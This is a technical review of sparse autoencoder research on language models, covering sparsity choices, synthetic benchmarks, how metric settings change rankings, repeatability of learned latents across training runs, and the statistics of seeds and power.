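where $h$ is the number of latents and $d_i$ is a decoder vector. Latents that mix in the same features become more alike, which raises $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the simulation, it was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Some of these curves are so flat near the minimum that they can rule out a very low L0 but can't identify the best one. The best L0 also depends on width: with only 25 latents for the 50 simulated features, it fell from 11 to about 7.6.

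Two SAEs can also have the same L0 at evaluation but different L0s during training. In the simulation, an SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 learned the correct features, while one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) changes L0 after training. A single HierarchicalTopK SAE, trained for every L0 up to 128, reconstructed at least as well as TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at 32, 64 or 128 when all were scored across that range. This test measures how well a design performs at L0s it wasn't trained for, as well as at the one it was.

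### Checking against known features

*SynthSAEBench* builds synthetic activations from features with known directions, so an SAE can be compared with them. Each activation has 768 dimensions and combines an average of 34 features from a set of 16,384. Of the full set, 10,880 are arranged in trees, where a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can occur only when a more general one such as "dog" does. Features directly under the same parent, such as two breeds of dog, never occur together. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, too few to give every feature its own.

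The benchmark has two main measures of true quality. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with true features one to one and averages their cosine similarity, as PW-MCC does for two runs. F1 treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best. If $p$ is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is really present, and $r$ is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, then

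$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

Chanin measured F1 on 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven L0 levels from 15 to 45. As L0 rose, F1 fell steadily for ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matching Pursuit, but for Matryoshka it peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. Comparing the designs only at an L0 of 15 therefore puts Matryoshka at a disadvantage, because the other four score highest there.

MCC, by contrast, rose slightly with L0 or levelled off. At a higher L0, latents detect more occurrences of their features but also fire more often when the features are absent. F1 penalises these false positives, while MCC only compares directions. So even when the true features are known, the best L0 depends on whether a researcher cares more about the directions or about when the latents fire.

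### Unequal tuning

Matryoshka's weakness at low L0 in these tests seems to come from dead latents. *SynthSAEBench* reduces their number with an extra loss designed for Matryoshka, which trains the dead latents in each nested dictionary on that dictionary's own error. The improvement was largest at low L0. *SynthSAEBench* also tunes JumpReLU's starting threshold and other settings for synthetic data. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean the gaps between designs partly reflect how much work went into each.

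All five designs used a learning rate of 0.0003, which may suit some better than others. Chanin also used this rate for every SAE trained on Gemma, so those experiments can't show whether the ranking would hold at another rate. Other researchers have used rates from 0.00007 for Gemma Scope to 0.001 in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

A new method can also be tested with more hyperparameter settings than its baselines. In tests on the small model Pythia-70M, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries six settings for TopK, five for an L1 penalty and twelve for an elastic net, which adds a second penalty and is closely related to the paper's own method. The six TopK settings are different values of $k$, so each sparsity level is tried once. The elastic net is tried with four values of its second penalty for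 each value of the first.

Trying more settings tends to raise a method's best score even when the settings make no difference. If a design's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of four runs will score on average 0.010 above the design's true mean, and the best of twelve 0.016 above it. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds would remove this advantage. But any real improvement from the extra tuning would remain, and the comparison would then be fair only if the baseline were tuned as thoroughly.

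### When the metric's settings change the answer

Chanin built versions of SCR, TPP and sparse probing for the synthetic features and compared their rankings of the 35 SAEs with the ranking by MCC. These are the Spearman correlations, with the number of latents zeroed or probed in brackets:

| Metric | Fewest latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 (10) | −0.15 (100) | −0.64 (500) |
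| TPP | −0.03 (10) | +0.46 (100) | +0.60 (500) |
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 (1) | +0.76 (4) | +0.49 (16) |
| Sparse probing, combined features | +0.48 (1) | +0.68 (4) | +0.87 (16) |

Better SAEs tended to score higher on SCR with 10 latents zeroed, but lower with 500 zeroed. The correlation with F1 also changed sign, from +0.41 to −0.42. One possible reason is that a good dictionary needs only one latent for the unwanted feature, so zeroing hundreds more mainly destroys useful information. In a worse dictionary, the feature may be spread over many latents, so zeroing more of them keeps helping.

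The result for 500 latents may not carry over to larger dictionaries, because 500 is 12% of the latents in a synthetic SAE but less than 1% of those in an SAE with 65,536. The 35 SAEs also differ in L0 as well as design, so a metric could reach the +0.65 correlation by ranking sparsity levels correctly, even if it ranked the designs badly at any one level.

TPP appears to improve as the benchmark zeroes more latents, but it correlated negatively with F1 at all three settings. Sparse probing correlated positively with MCC throughout, though the best number of latents depended on the task. For single features, almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate with 16 latents, so accuracy barely distinguished them. On the harder tasks, which combined two or three features, 16 latents gave the best ranking.

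The evidence on SCR's other settings is weaker. Chanin varied the probe's batch size and found that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from +0.54 at a batch size of 64 to +0.79 at the default of 16. This test used one set of tasks and 39 SAEs, including a perfect dictionary and three deliberately damaged ones. Over three sets of tasks, the average correlation at the default was only +0.64, so the other two sets must have averaged about +0.57. Changing the tasks can therefore lower the correlation about as much as changing the batch size. Chanin also tried other probe penalties in exploratory runs, and the overall findings did not change.

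Changing the synthetic features had a larger effect. With 10 latents zeroed, SCR's correlation was +0.90 when feature strengths varied more, +0.30 when features occurred half as often, and −0.10 when they occurred 1.5 times as often. Chanin concludes that this range is too wide for the choice of tasks to explain. But each figure comes from only five trained SAEs. By a rough calculation, two groups of five SAEs from the same population would have correlations this far apart more than one time in ten. The correlation for sparse probing, which Chanin considers much more reliable, ranged from 0.00 to +1.00 in the same test.

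### Noise that averages out and settings that do not

More runs can fix a noisy metric. Let $\mu_h(A)$ be the score that SAE $A$ would get on average when the metric uses setting $h$. If single scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ scores approaches $\mu_h(A)$ with a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. But $A$ can be ahead of $B$ at one setting and behind at another:

$$\mu_{10}(A) > \mu_{10}(B) \quad\text{and}\quad \mu_{500}(A) < \mu_{500}(B)$$

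More runs would then make the researcher more certain of two contradictory rankings.

Chanin's repeated scores for two Gemma Scope SAEs contain an example. These are their mean SCR scores over five runs:

| Latents zeroed | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 |

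The narrower SAE leads at 50 latents or fewer, and the wider one leads at 100 or more. The gap at 10 latents is about 20 standard errors, so it is certainly real for these two SAEs. The gap at 500 latents is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real too.

The order also depends on whether the benchmark zeroes the same number of latents in each SAE or the same share of the dictionary. Zeroing 20 latents in the wider SAE removes the same share as zeroing 5 in the narrower one, and the wider SAE then leads by 0.263 to 0.215. Karvonen and colleagues considered whether zeroing a fixed number could explain why most designs did worse on SCR as they got wider, while Matryoshka generally improved. They rejected this explanation because the pattern persisted when they zeroed different numbers of latents.

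TPP scores also depend on how many latents are zeroed. As Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma for longer, all four improved on TPP with 10 or fewer latents zeroed and got worse with 50 or more. Someone who used TPP to decide when to stop training would therefore reach opposite conclusions at these two settings.

Noise alone could explain some disagreements between settings, such as the correlation of −0.4 between sparse probing with one latent and with ten on Chanin's four close Matryoshka variants. Four items have only 24 possible orders, and 9 of them give a correlation of −0.4 or lower, so two unrelated rankings would disagree at least this much 37.5% of the time. Neither setting ranked the variants consistently across seeds, as the average correlation between seeds was −0.33 with one latent and +0.13 with ten. More seeds might remove the disagreement.

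## Can training be made more repeatable, and at what cost?

Researchers have several ways to make training runs agree more closely. Most of them lose latents, reconstruct less accurately or need much more computation.

### The case for measuring agreement

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. If a latent does not recur, others can't replicate findings that depend on it, and researchers have to relabel the latents after every training run. Agreement also matters when someone trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the dictionary. Outsiders can't check its latents against the data, but recurrence would at least show that the latents did not come from one lucky start. Steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) already rely on latents being well-defined units, but researchers usually don't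 check that they are.

This argument works only if agreement between runs is related to dictionary quality. In a synthetic test with 16 known features, repeated with five seeds, PW-MCC (the mean similarity of matched latents) tracked how well the latents matched the true features throughout training. By a rough calculation, two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6, so TopK's final score of 0.97 is far above chance, but the standard SAE's 0.63 is not.

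A language model probably has far more features than an SAE has latents. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 80 latents for 800 features, the match to the true features was 0.75 and the agreement between runs was 0.60. They then made some groups of features more common than others. The number of latents a group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power of 1.4, so a group ten times as common got about 25 times as many latents. Rare groups had too few latents to cover their features, which helps explain why rare latents differ most between runs.

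On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues compared seven dictionary designs with 16,384 latents, using three runs per setting. Runs of the same design agreed most for TopK and BatchTopK. TopK reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80, and BatchTopK was still improving after 250,000 steps. These are best-case figures, because they tried several settings for each design and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. The designs may therefore have differed in sparsity or reconstruction.

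Matched latents with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of their descriptions from 1 to 10, for 20 pairs in each of five bands of directional similarity. The average rating rose from 1.7 in the lowest band to 8.3 in the band above 0.58, which held 83% of all pairs.

Song and colleagues also propose using agreement to choose settings. Reconstruction in TopK SAEs always improves with a larger $k$, so it can't identify the best $k$, but in their synthetic tests agreement fell when $k$ was too large or too small. Real activations may not show the same pattern. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that agreement kept rising as $k$ fell from 80 to 32, so selecting for agreement alone would have led to the SAE with the worst reconstruction.

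### Penalising the weights

The simplest remedy adds a penalty on the SAE's own weights to the loss:

$$\lambda_w\left(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2\right)$$

Each term is a sum of squared weights. Many SAEs fix every decoder vector at length one. This makes the second term constant, so the penalty acts only on the encoder. A latent's encoder weights shrink towards zero unless the latent reduces the reconstruction error by more than those weights add to the penalty.

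*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tested a weight penalty on Pythia-70M with TopK SAEs, three seeds and four values of $k$. The penalty raised the share of live latents that runs had in common from less than 2% to about 35%, under the strict matching rule for encoders and decoders.

The penalty also killed about 90% of the latents. At $k = 40$, the number still alive fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. The baseline was also weak, since Paulo and Belrose's ordinary TopK SAEs had shared 42% of their latents on the larger Pythia-160M. The paper suggests that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size. An ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents might do as well, but the experiments did not include one.

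Steering also seemed to improve. A language model judged whether adding a latent's direction moved the text towards the described concept, and the success rate was 13.0% with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But this compares only one SAE of each kind, and the rates include only latents with a valid description. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, but only 185 of the 300 from the one trained with the penalty did. If the other 115 counted as failures, the rate with the penalty would be 8.0%, and chance could explain the difference from 6.3%.

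### Solving for the activations one input at a time

ConSDL, the method that *Beyond SAEs* introduces, removes the encoder. For each input $x$, it searches for the activations $a$ that solve

$$\min_{a \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}\,a - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j$$

The timed version of the search takes 30 steps. Each step changes the activations to reduce the error, subtracts a small amount from all of them and sets any negative ones to zero. This subtraction leaves the surviving activations too small, so a second search adjusts their sizes without it. Training then updates the decoder while the activations stay fixed. An extra term pushes apart latents that are active on the same input and point in similar directions.

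The idea is that a one-pass encoder gives inaccurate activations, and a decoder trained on them then learns worse directions. On synthetic data with 3,072 features, searching for better activations without changing a trained TopK dictionary raised their correlation with the true activations from 0.86 to 0.95. With 9,216 equally common features, the dictionary itself was wrong, and the same search didn't help. ConSDL uses the search from the start of training. With 12,288 equally common features, its latents had a mean similarity of 0.98 to the true directions, compared with 0.37 for the best competing method. However, these data fit ConSDL's assumptions, since every activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions.

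On real activations, the team compared ConSDL with six designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, MP-SAE and an identifiable SAE. Each configuration had three seeds, and for text the seed changed the order of the data as well as the initial weights. The headline gains of 17.6% and 35.9% are relative to the average of these six designs. The gains over the best of the six on each measure are mostly in image models. On CLIP, ConSDL was ahead by 4.8% and 16.8%. On Pythia-160M, it was 0.8% behind on decoders and 1.1% ahead on activations.

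The search makes ConSDL slow. With the largest dictionary on Pythia-160M, it took about 10 times as long as TopK to train on each token and 22 times as long to compute activations afterwards.

Duplicate latents can inflate decoder agreement. Without the term that pushes latents apart, ConSDL had a decoder similarity of 0.85 on CLIP instead of 0.78, but thousands of its latents were near-copies. Removing the copies brought the figure down to 0.78. Comparisons of agreement should therefore also report the number of duplicate and dead latents.

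### Narrowing the choice of dictionaries

Nelson and colleagues changed TopK to bring it closer to being identifiable. Ordinary activations can't be negative, so a dictionary often uses two latents for opposite directions. Their iSAE lets each latent take either sign and keeps the $k$ largest activations in absolute value. It also penalises sets of active latents whose decoder vectors are far from independent. The penalty covers only sets that occur in the data, because checking every possible set would be impractical. The iSAE encoder also refines its output over several steps, which helped on synthetic data but not on Pythia-160M.

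*Beyond SAEs* tested a version with the first two changes. Averaged over four models, its decoder similarity was slightly higher than TopK's (0.77 against 0.73), but its activation correlation was much lower (0.43 against 0.69). The size of the gap in activation correlation is uncertain, because for CLIP at the largest width, one table in the paper gives iSAE a correlation of 0.37 and another gives 0.59 for what appears to be the same set-up. Still, two SAEs with the same dictionary can activate different latents, so greater decoder similarity need not bring greater activation correlation.

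Archetypal SAEs anchor each latent to the data. The method first finds cluster centres $c_j$ among the activations, and each decoder vector then starts from a weighted average of them,

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

Latents built this way stay within the region the data occupy, which limits how much runs can differ. The original tests used vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from the design on text, and the ConSDL team could not get results steady enough to include. It is also unclear how much the anchoring itself improves agreement between runs, because every run in the original comparison started from the same decoder, and that also makes ordinary TopK SAEs agree more.

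Another approach orders the latents. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), as Gerasimov and colleagues describe it, trains ever longer prefixes of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation, so the first latents must be useful by themselves. Scores such as PW-MCC match latents regardless of position, so any gain must come from the limits that ordering places on what each latent can learn. Those limits don't always help. Matryoshka SAEs, which also use nested prefixes but only a few, had the lowest decoder similarity of the seven designs in *Beyond SAEs*, at 0.53.

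### Does reconstruction have to get worse?

Every restriction on the dictionary may exclude the one that reconstructs best. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this directly by changing how the loss weighs errors. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the ordinary loss gives latents in the quieter directions little influence. With $r$ for the reconstruction error and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the activations, they trained TopK SAEs on

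$$r^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\, r$$

At $\alpha = 0$, the reconstruction loss is the ordinary squared error, and larger values give more weight to lower-variance directions. As $\alpha$ rose, fewer latents were unstable, but explained variance fell substantially.

The cost is not the same everywhere: on GPT-2, ReLU SAEs paid for their agreement with poorer reconstruction, but JumpReLU at a high L0 did not. ConSDL's results on CLIP are just as mixed:

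| Latents | Design | L0 | Explained variance | Decoder similarity | Activation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | TopK | 128 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 3,072 | ConSDL | 121 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 6,144 | TopK | 32 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 6,144 | ConSDL | 35 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 12,288 | TopK | 64 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 12,288 | ConSDL | 63 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

In the narrowest pair, ConSDL's dictionaries agree much better than TopK's at about the same sparsity and explained variance. In the middle pair, where sparsity and explained variance are also nearly equal, the gain is only 0.02 to 0.03. In the widest pair, ConSDL leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, against 5% for TopK, so part of its gain may come from fitting the data less closely. The team also chose ConSDL's settings partly for their decoder similarity, but had no such choice with TopK because the target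 L0 fixed its $k$.

### Combining several runs

A researcher can also train several SAEs and combine them, instead of changing how each one trains. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes doing this by bagging or boosting. Bagging combines SAEs that were trained independently, while boosting generally trains each new model on the error left by the earlier ones. Bagging keeps every latent, including those found in only one run, so the dictionary grows in proportion to the number of SAEs. Eight SAEs with $k = 64$ could activate 512 latents on one input, so a fair comparison would need a single SAE with a similar L0.

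Other methods make the training runs influence each other. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* describes one, Mutual Feature Regularization, which trains several SAEs in parallel and rewards them for learning similar latents. Because the training objective includes agreement within the group, showing that the method is repeatable would require comparing separately trained groups.

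Gerasimov and colleagues keep the dictionary size fixed and select latents that recur across training runs. They pool latents from several TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds, adding a latent only if its similarity to every latent already in the pool is below 0.7. They then count how many runs contain a close counterpart of each pooled latent. The 16,384 latents that recur most often form a new SAE, which they train briefly on about 2 million tokens.

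The result had nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary SAE and far fewer unstable latents. An SAE made from the least frequent latents did worse than one that started from random weights and trained for equally long. Even four source runs gave a pool dominated by latents that recur often. The SAEBench scores were close to those of a standard SAE:

| Metric | Standard | Recurring latents |
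|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Autointerp | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| SCR, 20 | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| TPP, 20 | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Judging by Chanin's repeated scores for other SAEs, only the autointerp gain is clearly larger than scoring noise. That gain may still be partly due to chance in training, since the comparison appears to involve one SAE of each kind.

This is the best evidence that high agreement and good reconstruction can go together. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that it does not show that a single training run could achieve both. They also selected the latents for recurring in ordinary runs, which partly explains why the latents recur so often. A harder test would build two pools from separate sets of runs and compare them.

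Ten source runs would take about ten times the training compute of one, roughly the same increase as ConSDL, but the finished SAE takes no more compute to use than any other. Selection also discards rarely found latents, so Paulo and Belrose's latent for US Supreme Court citations might never enter such a dictionary.

### Repeatable but wrong

A repeatable method can still find the wrong features. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, is an extreme case. Apart from their signs, its directions are normally the same on every run over the same data, so its PW-MCC would be 1. Suppose that two features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), vary equally and tend to occur together. The principal components are then (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each of which mixes the two features equally. Reusing one seed for every SAE would also give perfect agreement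 without making the dictionary any better.

Trained SAEs can fail in the same way. In one of the synthetic tests in *Beyond SAEs*, with 9,216 features of unequal frequency, MP-SAE's decoders agreed better across seeds than TopK's (0.50 against 0.39), and the two designs had similar explained variance (0.42 for MP-SAE and 0.46 for TopK). But MP-SAE's latents had a mean similarity of only 0.18 to the true features, barely above chance, compared with 0.46 for TopK's. Ranking the two designs by decoder agreement would therefore have put the worse dictionary first. One warning sign was that activations had a correlation of just 0.02 between MP-SAE runs.

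Such cases were exceptions. Across all the designs and settings in those tests, agreement between decoders had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions, and for activations the correlation was 0.99. Some of this correlation reflects how hard each setting was, because large dictionaries and uneven frequencies lowered both agreement and recovery for most designs.

Nelson and colleagues argue that agreement between runs is a prerequisite for finding the real features. If the latents for one feature lie within 10° of it in two runs, they must lie within 20° of each other, so if they are further apart than that, at least one is more than 10° off. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since two latents can be 5° apart and both 60° from any real feature.

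Anyone who claims that a latent is a unit of the language model, rather than a product of one training run, therefore needs to show that it recurs across runs. They also need a different kind of evidence, such as an experiment in which changing the latent alters the model's behaviour as expected from its description. Weaker claims need less evidence, and Song and colleagues accept that latents from a single run are useful for exploration, but they ask for measured agreement when a claim concerns causes or safety.

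### Do benchmark scores become steadier too?

None of these papers tests whether more repeatable latents make benchmark scores vary less between runs. The nearest evidence is the probing experiment in *Beyond SAEs*. With the widest dictionaries on CLIP, at an L0 of about 128, decoder similarity between seeds was 0.78 for ConSDL and 0.27 for Matryoshka. Yet the image classification scores of both methods had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.01 when probing with one latent, and 0.00 with five.

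This is weak evidence against a benefit, because rounding could hide a large relative difference. Even with exact scores, three seeds per design are so few that one design's variance would have to be about 39 times the other's for the difference to be statistically significant. Probing scores averaged over many tasks also vary little in the first place. SCR would be a better test, since seeds accounted for much more of its variance among Chanin's close variants. Any improvement would reduce only training noise.

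## How many runs does a trustworthy ranking need, and what should be reported?

A ranking of designs should compare averages over several training runs, because any single run may be lucky. A researcher with a fixed budget can spend it on training more SAEs or on scoring the same ones more often. Suppose they train $R$ SAEs of one variant, each with its own seed, and score each SAE $m$ times. The variance of the variant's mean score is

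$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{training}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{scoring}}^2}{Rm}$$

Training more SAEs reduces both terms, while scoring each one more often reduces only the second. Here is the result for made-up standard deviations of 0.02 for training and 0.01 for scoring:

| SAEs trained | Scorings of each | Standard deviation of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0224 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.0205 |
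| 1 | 100 | 0.0200 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0129 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0092 |

Scoring one SAE a hundred times can't bring the figure below 0.02, because repeated scoring doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Training five SAEs and scoring each once cuts it by more than half. The formula doesn't include any shift that a shared corpus or judge causes in every score.

The best number of scorings per SAE also depends on cost. If training one SAE costs $c_{\text{training}}$ and scoring it once costs $c_{\text{scoring}}$, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

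$$m = \frac{\sigma_{\text{scoring}}}{\sigma_{\text{training}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{training}}}{c_{\text{scoring}}}}$$

If training takes three hours and scoring takes half an hour, the same standard deviations give $m = 1.2$, so scoring each SAE once is about right. If the two kinds of noise were equal and training took 12 hours, $m$ would be about five.

### The threshold for several runs

With one score for each SAE, the minimum reliable difference was $3.93\,s$. For $S$ scores on each side, Chanin gives

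$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}}$$

Chanin derives this for repeated scorings of two SAEs. It works equally well for training runs if $s$ is the standard deviation of scores across separately trained SAEs of the same variant, pooled over the two variants. If each SAE is scored only once, this $s$ already includes scoring noise.

| Runs per variant | $t$ | Threshold | Chanin's text |
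|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.303 | 4.30 s | |
| 3 | 2.776 | 2.27 s | about 1.6 s |
| 5 | 2.306 | 1.46 s | about 1.0 s |
| 10 | 2.101 | 0.94 s | |

The values in Chanin's text don't follow from the formula. They match what it gives without the factor $\sqrt{2}$, which was probably left out by mistake. Someone who used them would find a false difference between two equally good variants about 12% of the time with three runs and 15% with five, instead of 5%.

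Suppose that two designs have average scores of 0.800 and 0.808 and that $s$ is 0.005. The gap of 0.008 is below the threshold of 0.011 for three runs each, but above the threshold of 0.007 for five. Two runs each are of little use because they estimate $s$ so poorly.

### How many runs can detect a real gap?

The threshold limits false positives, but a real gap can also fail to reach it. Power is the probability that a test detects a gap that exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. If the gap is $d$ standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between runs of a variant, the number of runs per variant is roughly

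$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives about 16 runs for a gap of one standard deviation and four for a gap of two. Both are slightly too low, because the standard deviation itself has to be estimated from the runs. The t-test raises them to 17 and 6:

| Gap in standard deviations | Runs per variant for 80% power | Power with three runs |
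|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 8% |
| 1 | 17 | 16% |
| 2 | 6 | 46% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% |

Three runs are therefore enough to detect only large gaps. If three runs show no significant difference, the two variants may still differ by one or even two standard deviations.

Chanin's four close Matryoshka variants give some idea of the gaps to expect. After the variance due to seeds is subtracted from the variance between their averages, two typical variants differ by about 2.5 seed standard deviations on sae-probes at $k = 1$, 1.5 on autointerp and 1.1 on RAVEL disentangle. Detecting these gaps would take about 4, 9 and 14 runs per variant, respectively. These estimates are rough because they rest on three seeds. Chanin also averaged each run over nine checkpoints, so a researcher who scores only the final SAE would probably need more runs. On SCR with 20 latents zeroed, seeds could account for all the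 variance between the averages, so there is no gap to plan for.

A simulation can replace the formula when scores are not normally distributed. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a Mann-Whitney U test with five seeds failed to separate a new training method from its baselines in a noisy environment. To find out why, the paper resampled each method's five results, made the baselines' worst cases 1.5 times as bad as the new method's, and repeated the test on 4,000 simulated experiments. The test detected the difference in 33% of them with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. A real experiment with fifteen seeds then separated the new method from every baseline. The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the scores. It is useless with three runs per variant, because the p-value is 0.10 even if every run of one variant beats every run of the other.

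All these calculations need an estimate of the noise. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises running a pilot of about ten seeds, then deciding the smallest improvement that would matter. With ten seeds, the true standard deviation can still be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, and with three, from 0.5 to 6.3 times. The researcher should then fix the number of runs, because adding runs one at a time until the difference becomes significant would produce more than 5% false positives.

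*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) ranks language models by their results in games and estimates, for each number of seeds, what fraction of the gaps between pairs of models would be detectable at 5% significance and 80% power. An SAE paper that ranks many variants could report the same fraction.

### What should change from run to run?

Researchers faced this problem earlier in reinforcement learning, where scores vary greatly between seeds. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds for a t-test or a bootstrap test, and how both tests go wrong when their assumptions fail.

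In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of chance at a time, with 200 seeds for each, on five tasks including image and text classification. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Initial weights usually caused less than half as much, and data order and hyperparameter choice each had about the same effect as initial weights. They recommend using seeds to vary as many of these sources as possible. By this standard, an SAE study that changes only the initial weights would underestimate training noise.

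They also suggest asking how often a run of A would beat a run of B. If scores are normally distributed, a gap of one standard deviation means A wins 76% of the time, and a gap of two means 92%. Unlike a p-value, this percentage doesn't become more extreme just because there are more runs, so it helps show whether a statistically significant gap matters in practice.

Researchers can vary the data order and still compare variants fairly. In a paired design, they train all variants on one data order for seed 1, another for seed 2, and so on. The variants can also share initial weights if their dictionaries have the same shape. The researcher subtracts B's score from A's within each seed and averages the differences. If an easy data order raises both scores, its effect cancels, just as the effect of an easy sample of texts cancels when two SAEs are scored with the same seed. The variance of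 the difference is again multiplied by one minus the correlation between the two variants' scores, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it as much as doubling the number of runs. If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the estimate less precise. Sharma (2025) tested pairing in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, using a simulated economy to compare learned tax policies with and without a basic income over 22 shared seeds. The correlations were between 0.68 and 0.99. In one comparison, basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, but from −0.097 to 0.018 when Sharma treated the same runs as independent.

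Nobody has published the correlation between variants' SAE benchmark scores across shared seeds. Chanin trained all four Matryoshka variants with the same three seeds, but the published variance shares don't show whether a seed that helped one variant also helped the others. Pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom, since a paired t-test with $n$ seeds has $n - 1$ and an unpaired test has $2(n - 1)$. With three seeds, pairing lowers the difference needed for significance only if the correlation exceeds about 0.58, and with five, only if it exceeds about 0.31. Analysing all the variants together, with each seed as a block, leaves more degrees of freedom than a paired test of two variants.

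Shared starting weights also make latents match for reasons unrelated to the data, as in Gemma Scope. A paired design therefore suits comparing scores, but not counting the latents two variants share.

### Uncertain ranks, many metrics and lucky seeds

A list from first to last place doesn't show how uncertain the places are, so a report can give each variant a range of ranks instead. Suppose A, B, C and D average 0.80, 0.81, 0.83 and 0.86, and a difference is reliable if it exceeds 0.025. D is reliably ahead of the others, so it ranks first. C is reliably behind D and ahead of A, so it ranks 2–3. B is reliably behind only D, so it ranks 2–4. A is reliably behind C and D, so it ranks 3–4. Resampling the runs and ranking the variants each time also gives ranges, but three runs have only ten distinct resamples, so these ranges would tend to be too narrow.

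The threshold in this method must account for the number of pairs of designs compared. With seven designs and three runs each, pooling all 21 runs to estimate $s$ gives a threshold of about $1.75\,s$ for any one pair. Tukey's method raises it to about $2.8\,s$, which keeps the chance of any false difference among the 21 pairs at 5%.

Having many metrics causes the same problem. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With Chanin's 34 metrics and three runs per variant, the gap needed for significance rises from $2.27\,s$ to about $6.4\,s$, which few real gaps would reach. This is stricter than necessary, because many of the 34 are the same metric at different settings. A better plan is to name one main metric in advance, test it at the 5% level, and present the others as exploratory.

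Reporting only the best of several seeds overstates how good a design is, as does reporting only the best of several hyperparameter settings. If a team compares its best of five runs with a single run of an equally good design, its own design will appear better 83% of the time. Releasing the best SAE for others to use is reasonable, but the paper should give the scores of all five. Scoring the released SAE again with new scoring seeds would show how good that SAE is, but not the design.

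### What it costs

On one H100, Chanin needed about 3 hours to train an SAE on 300 million tokens and about 12 hours for 1.5 billion. For a comparison of two variants, the training costs in H100-hours are:

| Gap to detect | SAEs in total | 300 million tokens | 1.5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 34 | 102 | 408 |
| 2 standard deviations | 12 | 36 | 144 |
| 3 standard deviations | 8 | 24 | 96 |

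Scoring SAEs can take nearly as much compute as training them. Sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL each take 20 to 40 minutes per SAE, while the reconstruction metrics and sae-probes take 5 to 15 minutes once the language model's activations are stored. Chanin spent 500 to 650 H100-hours scoring about 240 checkpoints on all the metrics, or more than two hours each. The faster metrics are also the most reliable, so a researcher short on compute can usually drop the others and train more SAEs.

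With about 40 H100-hours, a researcher could train two variants on 300 million tokens with six seeds each, and score them on reconstruction and sae-probes. Using two new seeds at each of three sparsity levels would take the same compute. The average difference would still use six runs per variant, and the researcher could also see whether it held across the levels, though two runs are too few to test any one level alone.

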